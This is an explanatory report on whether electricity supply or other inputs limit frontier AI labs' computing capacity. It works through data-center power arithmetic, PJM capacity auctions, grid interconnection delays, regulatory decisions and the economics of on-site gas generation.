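# Electricity as a limit on frontier AI labs, and intelligence per watt as a measure of competition

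## How AI data centers use electricity and what makes an input the limit

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their models run on specialized chips in data centers, the largest of which can now draw more than a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a large city. Some people in the industry argue that electricity and places where data centers are allowed will limit the labs more than anything else. Others expect chips or money to run short first. If power becomes scarce, a lab's position will depend partly on how much useful work it gets from each watt. Researchers have proposed measuring this as intelligence per watt, which divides a model's average accuracy on a set of tasks by the average power drawn while it answers.

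### Power, energy and the work they pay for

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 10-watt bulb left on for an hour uses 10 watt-hours. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours on a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An average US household uses around 29,000 watt-hours a day.

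Energy matters for bills and emissions. Grid operators worry more about power, because supply has to match the combined draw of all users at every moment, including the annual peak. Planners therefore work out how much capacity they can rely on at that peak (accredited capacity) and how much of it remains for new users (headroom). Average power is energy divided by time. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 1 GW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses that figure to show the size of a single OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas. Most public figures on data-center capacity come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing, money and power behind AI.

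Labs use this electricity for training and inference. Training makes a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting it in response. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The final training run of Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Ostrovsky. Labs use many times as much computing for experiments as for final runs. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research (which includes training), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

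Training and inference place different demands on the grid. During training, thousands of chips must keep exchanging updates to one shared model, so labs have mostly kept them on one campus with one very large electricity supply. Labs can easily split inference among many smaller sites.

### From the grid connection to the chip

A data center usually takes its electricity from high-voltage transmission lines. To connect to them, it goes through a process called interconnection, in which the utility studies the request, the parties sign an agreement, and the necessary equipment is built. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists this equipment as large transformers, switchgear and in some cases a whole new substation. Transformers lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use, and switchgear cuts off a circuit when something fails. At Abilene, an existing 200 MW substation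 was enough for the first two buildings, but the other six needed a second substation of 1 GW. The developer also put gas turbines on the site. Engineers call this on-site or behind-the-meter generation, because the power doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Diesel generators provide backup if the main supply fails.

Inside the data center, cables carry power to racks of servers. One Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, and draws more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries the heat to a water circuit, and chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors. The cooling equipment also uses electricity.

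A site's size can be given as its facility power, which is everything it draws, or its IT power, which is the part that reaches the computing equipment. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Operators usually report PUE as an average over a year; Google's was 1.09 in 2025. The ratio at full load is more useful for sizing a grid connection, and it tends to be higher because chillers use the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a given site.

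Even IT power is well above what the chips themselves use. Epoch AI worked through the layers for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 servers. A server draws 1.53 times as much as the GPUs in it. Switches and other equipment between the servers multiply that by 1.14, and a peak PUE of 1.4 covers the rest:

1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

Of every 100 MW that enters such a site at full load, about 40 MW therefore goes to the GPUs. Roughly 22 MW goes to the other parts inside the servers, 9 MW to equipment outside the servers, and 29 MW to cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

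Facility power is roughly 2.5 times chip power, so a 1 GW facility has 1,000 ÷ 2.5 = 400 MW for the chips alone. Nvidia rates its H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 700 watts, so 400 MW is enough for about 570,000 of them. This estimate is rough because older servers have more overhead than the GB200. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the IT power for an H100 at about 1,450 watts, so at a peak PUE of 1.4 the same facility could run about 490,000. Newer chips each use more power and do more computation with it. The full Abilene campus has about 1.2 GW for 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 3 kW of facility power per chip.

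### How much capacity exists, and how fast it grows

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips would have needed about 30 GW to run all at once, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying the number of chips the main manufacturers had sold by their rated power and then by 2.5. Actual consumption is lower than this capacity. At the large sites Epoch AI tracks, average draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

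No equally complete count exists for late 2026, but a partial count from the group's database covered 99 sites by late November, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold about 46% of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30% to 79%. Scaling up in proportion would give about 44 GW of facility power worldwide, but that figure is uncertain because the range is wide and a share of computing only approximates a share of power.

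In Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Axel Campos and Ben Cottier report that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis held the record in late November 2026, at 1,246 MW, followed by Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. The exact order is uncertain because much of the data comes from satellite photographs of cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

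The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI together with EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for US utilities. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) starts from a simple relation. The power that a training run needs grows with the amount of computing, and shrinks if the run lasts longer or the chips do more per watt. Computing for frontier models has grown about 4 times a year, the length of runs 1.26 times and chip efficiency up to 1.4 times, which gives

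4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.3

so the power for the largest runs has a little more than doubled each year. The forecast assumes that runs cannot keep getting longer at the old pace, since many already last more than 100 days and a lab that waits too long falls behind its rivals. That pushes expected growth to between 2.2 and 2.9 times a year. From about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest single run would reach 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

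This forecast is of demand, and Epoch AI notes that the work did not model in detail whether anyone can supply so much power. It doubts the upper end most. Demand could also be lower than forecast, because if training runs stop getting longer, labs might accept slower growth in computing instead of building bigger clusters. Even a run at the low end, 4 GW, would probably have to span several campuses. The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW of IT power when it is complete in 2028. Google DeepMind has already trained Gemini models across several campuses on a smaller scale.

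### Planned and operating capacity at Stargate

Companies have announced far more AI computing capacity than they have running. One example is Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found seven US sites that together have more than 9 GW of planned facility power.

| Site | Planned facility power | Main source of electricity |
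|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and the grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly new plants and storage that the developer will fund |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 70% solar, wind and batteries |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | The local utility, DTE Energy |
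| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Probably the grid |

In April 2026 only Abilene was running. Epoch AI first put it at 0.6 GW, then halved the figure after Oracle posted that 200 MW of IT power was in operation. A week after Oracle's post, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Both statements can be true because "securing" capacity means having agreements for it, and years may pass before the chips switch on.

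Abilene's capacity then grew quickly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its IT power at 206 MW at the end of 2025, 618 MW on September 10, 2026, when Oracle confirmed that six of eight buildings were ready, and 824 MW on November 1. The last figure is inferred from the pace of construction. If it is right, Abilene now has its full 1.2 GW of facility power, about an eighth of the seven-site plan. That is somewhat later than Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which had the site passing 1 GW in July 2026. Most of the other sites have completion dates in late 2028.

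### Who holds the power

At Abilene, OpenAI rents chips that Oracle owns, on a campus built by a developer called Crusoe. Cloud companies likewise own virtually all the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI relies chiefly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' chips, which they share with search, advertising and outside customers. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

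OpenAI is the only lab that has published its capacity in units of power over several years. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The best figure for Anthropic is 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, but it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, so it deserves some caution.

Labs rent capacity, so it can pass from one to another. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the adjoining 900 MW project. Anthropic now uses Colossus 1, the Memphis site that xAI built for itself. A lab can run short because a rival signed first, even while the industry has room to grow. A lab with good contracts may also avoid a national shortage.

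### What a binding constraint looks like

Any large input to AI can be expensive or slow to arrive. An input is the binding constraint only if its shortage sets total output, so that more of anything else adds little. Take the 1 GW facility again, with H100s that need 1.75 kW of facility power each (700 watts times 2.5). The number of chips at work is

the smaller of: chips on hand, or facility power ÷ 1.75 kW

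Suppose the lab has 700,000 chips. The site can power about 571,000 of them, so the other 129,000 go unused. Power is the limit, because another 100 MW would let the lab run 57,000 more chips, while buying 100,000 more chips wouldn't increase the number it can run. If the lab instead has only 400,000 chips, they need 700 MW and the remaining 300 MW goes unused. Chips are then the limit, and an extra power plant wouldn't help until more chips arrive.

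Real sites are less rigid, since an operator who is short of power can replace old chips with more efficient ones. The limiting input can also change from one year to the next. For example, a site may be short of power until a new substation opens, and then be short of chips.

Outsiders rarely have figures for both power and chips, so the most direct sign of which one is the limit is idle equipment. A shortage of power should leave chips in storage and finished halls switched off, while a shortage of chips should leave halls with a live power connection empty. Some delay is normal, however, because chips usually start running weeks or months after delivery. Two buildings at Abilene looked complete from above in March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that they began operating only in late May. Photographs don't show whether they were waiting for electricity, chips or electricians.

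Rising prices can also be a sign that electricity is scarce. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centers. But Ostrovsky also reports the view that the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts caused the increase, and prices rose much less in Texas, where data centers are multiplying too.

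Buyers will also pay more to get power sooner. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power supports about $26 billion of servers and networking, so waiting for a grid connection can leave a lot of money idle. At least three of the Stargate sites will burn gas on site to avoid such waits, which Epoch AI expects to save time and raise costs. It may not always save time. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes unexpected trouble with this strategy. Paying a premium for speed is good evidence that power is scarce when buyers want it, but weaker evidence that power is the binding constraint, because a buyer who pays and gets the turbines can still build a site of the same size.

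## The case that electricity supply is the limit

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made this case in its 2025 paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The paper starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity, and treats access to advanced chips as secondary. CSIS infers this partly from how developers choose sites. Developers care most about speed-to-power, or how soon a site can draw electricity, and much less about the price of power or land. For its first Memphis data center, xAI rented mobile gas generators because a full grid connection would have taken too long, even though the generators cost far more to run than a large power plant.

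Labs can afford this because electricity is a small part of what a data center costs. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from the chip and data-center research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Anthropic's implied revenue at tens of billions of dollars a year for each gigawatt, so a two-year wait would cost far more than expensive power does. They expect the US grid to fall well behind demand, and forecast that yearly additions of US data-center capacity will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. In the same forecast, power plants add barely 15 GW a year of capacity that planners can rely on, rising to a little over 20 GW by the end of the decade. They find that spare capacity on US grids is already close to zero and expect it to turn negative by 2027.

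SemiAnalysis sells the data behind these forecasts, and the article advertises several of the company's models. Outsiders can't check most of the inputs, and an alarming forecast is good for sales. CSIS takes its count of planned data centers from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't an independent check on demand. Supply is easier to verify because grid operators publish their own figures.

CSIS argues that electricity limits how much computing the United States can build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue instead that the grid can't keep up, and that developers will respond by generating power on site for more than half of new capacity from 2028. If they are right, a grid shortage changes where and how labs build, but total capacity still grows very fast.

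### Why nameplate capacity misleads

CSIS counts 1,318 GW of nameplate capacity at US power plants, 172 GW more than in 2010. Electricity use barely grew for most of that time, but the country has less capacity to spare than this suggests, because nameplate capacity is the most a plant can produce under ideal conditions. Planners need to know what a plant will produce when supply is tightest, so they credit each type of plant with only a percentage of its nameplate capacity. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, calls this percentage the effective load carrying capability, or ELCC. Gas plants lose credit because winter storms can interrupt their fuel supply. Solar farms lose most of theirs because many of the riskiest hours come after sunset.

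CSIS used PJM ratings of 78% for gas and 13% for solar. The nameplate capacity needed to serve 1 GW of firm demand, meaning demand that the grid must be able to meet at any hour, is then

1 GW ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.3 GW of gas

1 GW ÷ 0.13 ≈ 7.7 GW of solar

The same arithmetic explains how nameplate capacity could grow while reliable capacity stood still. PJM rates coal at 84%, so a 1 GW coal plant counts for 0.84 GW. If it closes and a 1 GW solar farm opens, nameplate capacity stays the same but accredited capacity falls by 0.71 GW. New plants also have to make up for the capacity lost to retirements before they can serve data centers, which is why CSIS welcomes the recent delays in closing coal plants.

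The ratings CSIS used match those in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2026/2027 Base Residual Auction*, which cover the year to May 2027. PJM's newest set, *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, is for the auction due in December 2026 and gives gas and solar less credit.

| Type of plant | Rating for 2026/27 | Nameplate for 1 GW of firm demand | Rating for 2029/30 | Nameplate for 1 GW of firm demand |
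|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 1.1 GW | 96% | 1.0 GW |
| Gas, combined cycle | 78% | 1.3 GW | 75% | 1.3 GW |
| Gas, combustion turbine | 68% | 1.5 GW | 59% | 1.7 GW |
| Four-hour battery | 57% | 1.8 GW | 57% | 1.8 GW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 2.9 GW | 37% | 2.7 GW |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 13% | 7.7 GW | 7% | 14.3 GW |

A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat of its gas turbine to make more electricity, while a plain combustion turbine lets that heat escape. The solar requirement has nearly doubled. As Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain, solar farms in a region all produce at about the same time, so each new one adds power in hours when the others have already left little risk of a shortage. Similarly, once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover short emergencies, the remaining risk comes from longer ones.

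PJM's ratings measure how much the next plant of each type would add to reliable supply, so they are suitable for working out what a new data center needs. They are less suited to judging a whole fleet, because they don't credit existing solar farms for having removed some of the risk of afternoon shortages. CSIS applied the ratings to every plant in the country and concluded that effective US capacity had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. CSIS calls the adjustment rough, and other regions rate the same plants differently, so the possible fall is much less certain than the stagnation.

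### Headroom on the largest US grid

PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to be available in a future year and customers commit to cut their use on request. The results give the best public measure of headroom, the accredited capacity left after covering peak demand and reserves.

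For the year from June 2027 to May 2028, the auction secured 134,478 MW. Utilities that arrange their own supply committed another 11,299 MW. After a small allowance for customers who respond to high prices, PJM needed about 152,294 MW:

134,478 + 11,299 − 152,294 = −6,517 MW

PJM said the auction was the first to miss the requirement since its capacity auctions began in 2007. It bought enough capacity for a reserve margin of 14.4%, against a target of 20%. The reserve margin is the capacity above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. PJM calculates it from installed capacity, before discounting each plant, so the gap looks larger than it would in discounted capacity.

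The next auction, in July 2026, went no better. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows how the operator got from a forecast of peak demand to the requirement. It wants installed capacity 20% above the peak, and each installed megawatt counts on average for about 0.783 accredited megawatts. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.783 gives about 0.94, and with the exact factor the calculation is

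capacity needed: 165,954 × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW

capacity secured: 138,318 + 10,864 = 149,182 MW

headroom: 149,182 − 156,013 = −6,831 MW

| Year of supply | Target reserve margin | Margin bought in the auction | Price per MW-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 17.7% | 21.7% | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | 17.8% | 18.6% | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | 20.0% | 14.4% | $333.44 |
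| 2028/29 | 20.0% | 14.4% | $325.00 |

A stricter target explains part of this swing, but most of it is real tightening. Higher prices haven't yet brought in many new plants. PJM bought 3,733 MW more in the July auction than in the previous one, but only 525 MW of the increase came from new or expanded generation. That is less than half of what PJM would need for one more campus the size of Abilene. Most of the other added capacity came from better ratings for existing plants and from plants that had stayed out of the previous auction.

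PJM could miss its reliability standard without having a blackout. The standard allows for one shortage in ten years, and PJM (2026) describes the consequence of missing it as "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk". The auction rules also contributed to the shortfall. A price cap excluded some offers, although PJM would still have been about 5,550 MW short if it had accepted every megawatt offered. The auction took place about 23 months before the year it covered, instead of the usual three years or more, which left too little time to build a new gas plant in response to the price.

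The demand forecast is a bigger source of doubt. Calpine Solutions' *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025) attributes 5,100 MW of that year's 5,250 MW increase in expected peak demand to data centers, many of which don't exist yet. If peak demand in 2028/29 is 4.4% lower than PJM assumed, the gap disappears.

In April 2026, Ascend Analytics predicted in *Key Implications of PJM's Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* that demand forecasts might become more cautious once someone had to pay for the capacity they called for. Something like that may be happening. PJM had planned an emergency purchase, which it calls a backstop, of about 6,800 MW to cover the shortfall. In November 2026, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank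 Jefferies estimated the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 MW, a cut of more than 90%, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users.

This weakens the claim that PJM is about to run out of power, since some of the expected data centers were evidently speculative, but it doesn't show that capacity is plentiful. Utilities may also have cut their forecasts because some projects can't be ready in time, which would be a symptom of the shortage. S&P Global (2026) found that PJM's 2026 forecast was lower for the next few years and higher for the long term. PJM's planning figures for the auction due this month showed peak demand rising by another 5,963 MW, to 171,916 MW.

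The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that 13 of 23 areas in North America face possible electricity shortfalls over the next decade, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, forecast that it wouldn't have enough power for the summer of 2028.

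### Where a connection request loses time

A developer that asks a utility for power may join a long queue of requests, many of which will never lead to a building. Developers often apply in several places for one project, or apply before they have a customer. In October 2025, data centers were seeking 143.5 GW on the main Texas grid, whose record for total demand was 85.9 GW.

Engineers then model the grid at its peak with the new user added. If the model shows that a line or transformer would overload, they design an upgrade and estimate its cost. The developer uses the estimate to decide whether to go on. If a project withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for projects behind it in the queue, because those studies may have assumed that it would pay for an upgrade. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm that was already running when such a restudy raised its bill for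 upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million.

The best figures on delay are for power plants, which go through a separate but similar process. Since 2000, 72% of their connection requests have been withdrawn. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. The median wait for a connection rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Many grid operators now study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal does less damage, and charge higher deposits to discourage speculative requests.

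After signing an agreement, the utility still has to obtain large transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, and sometimes strengthen lines far from the site, before it can deliver power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because the equipment isn't available. The developer may have put up a large financial guarantee by then, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

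If the region has no spare capacity, someone also needs to build a power plant, which usually takes longest. Gas turbines and the transformers that raise a plant's output to grid voltage now take three to four years to arrive, compared with a historical norm of about 18 months. A gas plant that once took two years to build now takes at least four, and a combined-cycle plant can take six. A developer who started in December 2026 could therefore expect power at the end of 2030 at the earliest. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues looked for plants already under construction and concluded that the US will add less than 10 GW of gas in each of 2026 and 2027.

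Faster studies alone wouldn't solve this. The line at PJM was once the main obstacle, but getting from an agreement to a working plant is now harder. About 57 GW of power plants in PJM have finished their studies and have an agreement or the offer of one. But since 2020, projects totaling about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas, have fallen through after signing. Permits caused 29% of the changes to project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains caused 23%.

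### What federal regulators have decided

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity markets and interstate transmission, and the states oversee retail service. Connecting a data center involves both, so federal and state regulators dispute who sets the rules. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to start writing a national rule on large electricity users, according to the law firm White & Case.

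FERC has so far worked through the grid operators. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional operators under its authority to justify their rules for connecting large users or propose better ones. The deadline is August 17 (Linklaters, 2026). FERC also told each operator to explain within 30 days how it would ensure enough generation for these users. Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* (2026) notes that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration had suggested. The orders don't cover regions without such an operator, although FERC left open the possibility of acting there later. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them.

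In December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant unclear and unreasonable, and ordered PJM to offer several kinds of service. One lets a data center reserve only the power it expects to take from the grid, so PJM doesn't have to find capacity for the rest. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* suggests this could spare some developers costly upgrades and long delays.

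In June 2026 FERC approved a fast track for power plants. PJM will consider up to 10 requests a year for two years, each for a plant of at least 250 MW that can start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). Twenty plants of the minimum size would have a nameplate capacity of 5 GW. If all were combined-cycle gas, they would count for 3.75 GW, a little over half of the July shortfall. Because turbines take three to four years to arrive, a gas project probably needs to have them on order already to qualify.

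PJM's plans for the data centers themselves have gone less smoothly. In the summer of 2026 it proposed that new large users bring their own capacity, have the emergency purchase cover them, or accept cuts when supply is short (Data Center Frontier, *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*). FERC approved only part of the purchase plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the sale it had meant to open on September 30 (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In October FERC rejected most of the plan for cuts because it found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Developers in PJM, the largest US grid, still don't know on what terms they can connect before enough new plants are ready.

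### Unpowered buildings and idle chips

The best-known examples of finished buildings without electricity are in Santa Clara, California. Gittelsohn and Ma (2025), in *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power*, found two there in November 2025. Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data-center developers, had applied to build in 2019, and six years later its four-story building was an empty shell. Stack Infrastructure had a vacant building nearby. Both buildings were designed for 48 MW each. The city's utility was spending $450 million on upgrades it expected to finish in 2028.

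These buildings show that power can hold up a project for years, but they are weak evidence about frontier labs. Together they would use 96 MW, less than a tenth of what a large AI campus uses, and they were meant for cloud customers who need to be close to a city. They held no idle chips, and an empty shell ties up only part of a project's money. Digital Realty spends 20% to 25% of the cost on the shell and the rest on preparing it for customers. The shortage also wasn't total, since Stack was advertising 12 MW for immediate use and Digital Realty hoped to have its full supply by the end of 2025.

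In Northern Virginia, the main utility, Dominion Energy, said in 2024 that waits to connect large data centers would grow by one to three years, and that some would last as long as seven. A Digital Realty spokesman said a three-year wait was typical in most of the United States. In Oregon, Amazon filed a complaint alleging that a utility had denied it enough power for four data centers. A seven-year wait is the extreme case, and developers can build elsewhere. CSIS reports that those building data centers for training, which don't need to be near users, are already moving to states such as Louisiana and Mississippi.

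The evidence that chips are sitting idle consists mostly of statements. CSIS asserts that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own, but it doesn't say how many chips are idle. The best-known statement is by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in. He blamed a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings that are ready to use and have power, so he was describing a shortage of finished data centers, and electricity was only one part of it.

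Other executives have spoken about power more generally. Works in Progress quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicted that every future data center would be "power-limited", and Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that the abundance of AI would be limited by the abundance of energy. These executives know their own supply problems better than outsiders do, but they also have reasons to stress them. Altman was addressing lawmakers who can make power plants easier to build, and Huang sells chips partly on how much work they do per watt. Nadella's remark is the strongest evidence because it describes a problem Microsoft had at the time, and because investors don't like to hear that expensive chips are sitting unused.

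### Delivery, peak hours and annual energy

Works in Progress agrees that the availability of electricity is the main bottleneck, but argues that the United States has enough energy and that the difficulty is connecting new users and plants to the grid. Planners size the system for a peak that lasts a few hours a year, and much of it is little used the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused half the time.

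The solar calculation shows that a source's annual energy output can differ widely from its contribution at peak demand. If solar panels produce a fifth of their nameplate capacity on average, 7.7 GW of them would generate about one and a half times the energy that a 1 GW data center uses in a year. Planners using CSIS's ratings would still count them as just enough to serve it, because little of that energy arrives when the grid is most likely to run short.

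The electricity available to a data center also depends on its location. When xAI's Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines while it waited for upgrades. The region had power, but the local equipment couldn't deliver it. PJM has the same problem on a larger scale. Its *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) identifies two zones, Dominion's in Virginia and Commonwealth Edison's around Chicago, that couldn't import enough power in some emergencies. The Chicago zone's import limit fell by 68% in a year, partly because of data center growth. Without more transmission, a new plant elsewhere in PJM would do little for either zone.

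These points are right, and they weaken any claim that the country can't generate enough electricity over a year. They weaken CSIS's argument less, because it concerns how soon a particular site can get reliable power. They matter most for the remedy, because if the shortage lasts only a few hours a year, grid operators could connect some users before all the upgrades are finished, as Texas already does with power plants that agree to shut down when lines are full. But a data center that runs day and night also draws power in peak hours, so planners must find capacity for it unless it can generate its own power or cut its use at those times.

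## The case that AI companies can get enough power at a price they will pay

Four researchers at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Epoch AI's reasoning, as Ostrovsky restated it in July 2026, is that electricity costs little next to the hardware it runs, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too, even if the price rises a lot. Higher prices also give suppliers a reason to build. US power generation hasn't grown in decades, but neither has demand, and the inflation-adjusted price of electricity has barely changed since the early 2000s. If generation stopped growing because demand did, that is poor evidence that the country can't build more.

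### What expensive electricity adds to the bill

A 1 GW site running at full power all year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh, or 8.76 million MWh

A 1 GW site running at full capacity all year would pay $438 million for electricity at $50 per MWh. If the price doubled to $100, it would pay another $438 million a year. The actual increase would be smaller, because large sites rarely draw their full capacity.

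Works in Progress puts the cost of the 1.2 GW Abilene campus at well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives a similar figure of $30 billion, about $20 billion of it for chips. Spread over five years, $33 billion is $6.6 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the site's yearly cost by about 6%, and electricity's share of that cost from 6% to 12%. The Dutch bank Rabobank estimates the share at 10 to 15%.

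Waiting for power costs far more than paying extra for it. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that an AI cloud company earns $10 to $12 billion a year from each gigawatt. One year's revenue would cover the extra $438 million a year for at least 22 years. Revenue overstates the loss, since a developer who expects power to be late can delay buying chips. But if the chips are already in the building, leaving them idle for a year wastes about $6.6 billion, or 15 times the extra annual cost of electricity.

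The same figures give a rough ceiling on what an operator could pay for electricity. After $6.6 billion for buildings and hardware, $3.4 to $5.4 billion of the revenue is left, enough to pay $390 to $620 per MWh if all of it went to electricity. Rabobank's range is $100 to $165 per MWh for on-site power and $90 to $95 for grid power, so the operator could easily afford even the most expensive on-site plant.

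SemiAnalysis, which published the Pandey article, has since given a much larger revenue figure. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write that a lab selling access to its models can earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to pay for a power plant in 20 days. The argument does not depend on this figure, which would apply only to a gigawatt used solely to serve paying customers at today's prices. OpenAI used about half its computing for research in 2025, and prices would probably fall if every lab had much more capacity to sell.

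Rabobank accepts that power is a small cost but still calls it "the single binding constraint on whether a facility generates revenue". Both can be true, because the small cost lets labs outbid almost any other buyer for electricity but doesn't create new capacity. Epoch AI's argument also depends on suppliers responding to the high price by building more within the two or three years that matter to a lab.

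### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Ostrovsky's example of a fast response is xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. As Pandey and colleagues describe it, the company rented 16 MW turbines small enough for ordinary trucks, along with 34 truck-mounted engines, and so avoided the wait for new equipment. Other developers can copy this only while there are machines left to rent. Most have to order new ones, and at the end of 2025 Pandey and colleagues gave these costs and waiting times:

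| Equipment | Cost per kW | Wait for delivery | Time to install | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines based on jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | Waste fuel below full load |
| Industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks | Slower to start |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for large ones | A big site needs hundreds |
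| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | No estimate | Weeks | Cost, and cells last 5–6 years |

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. All four options are faster than the large combined-cycle plants that utilities prefer, which take about two years to build after the turbines arrive.

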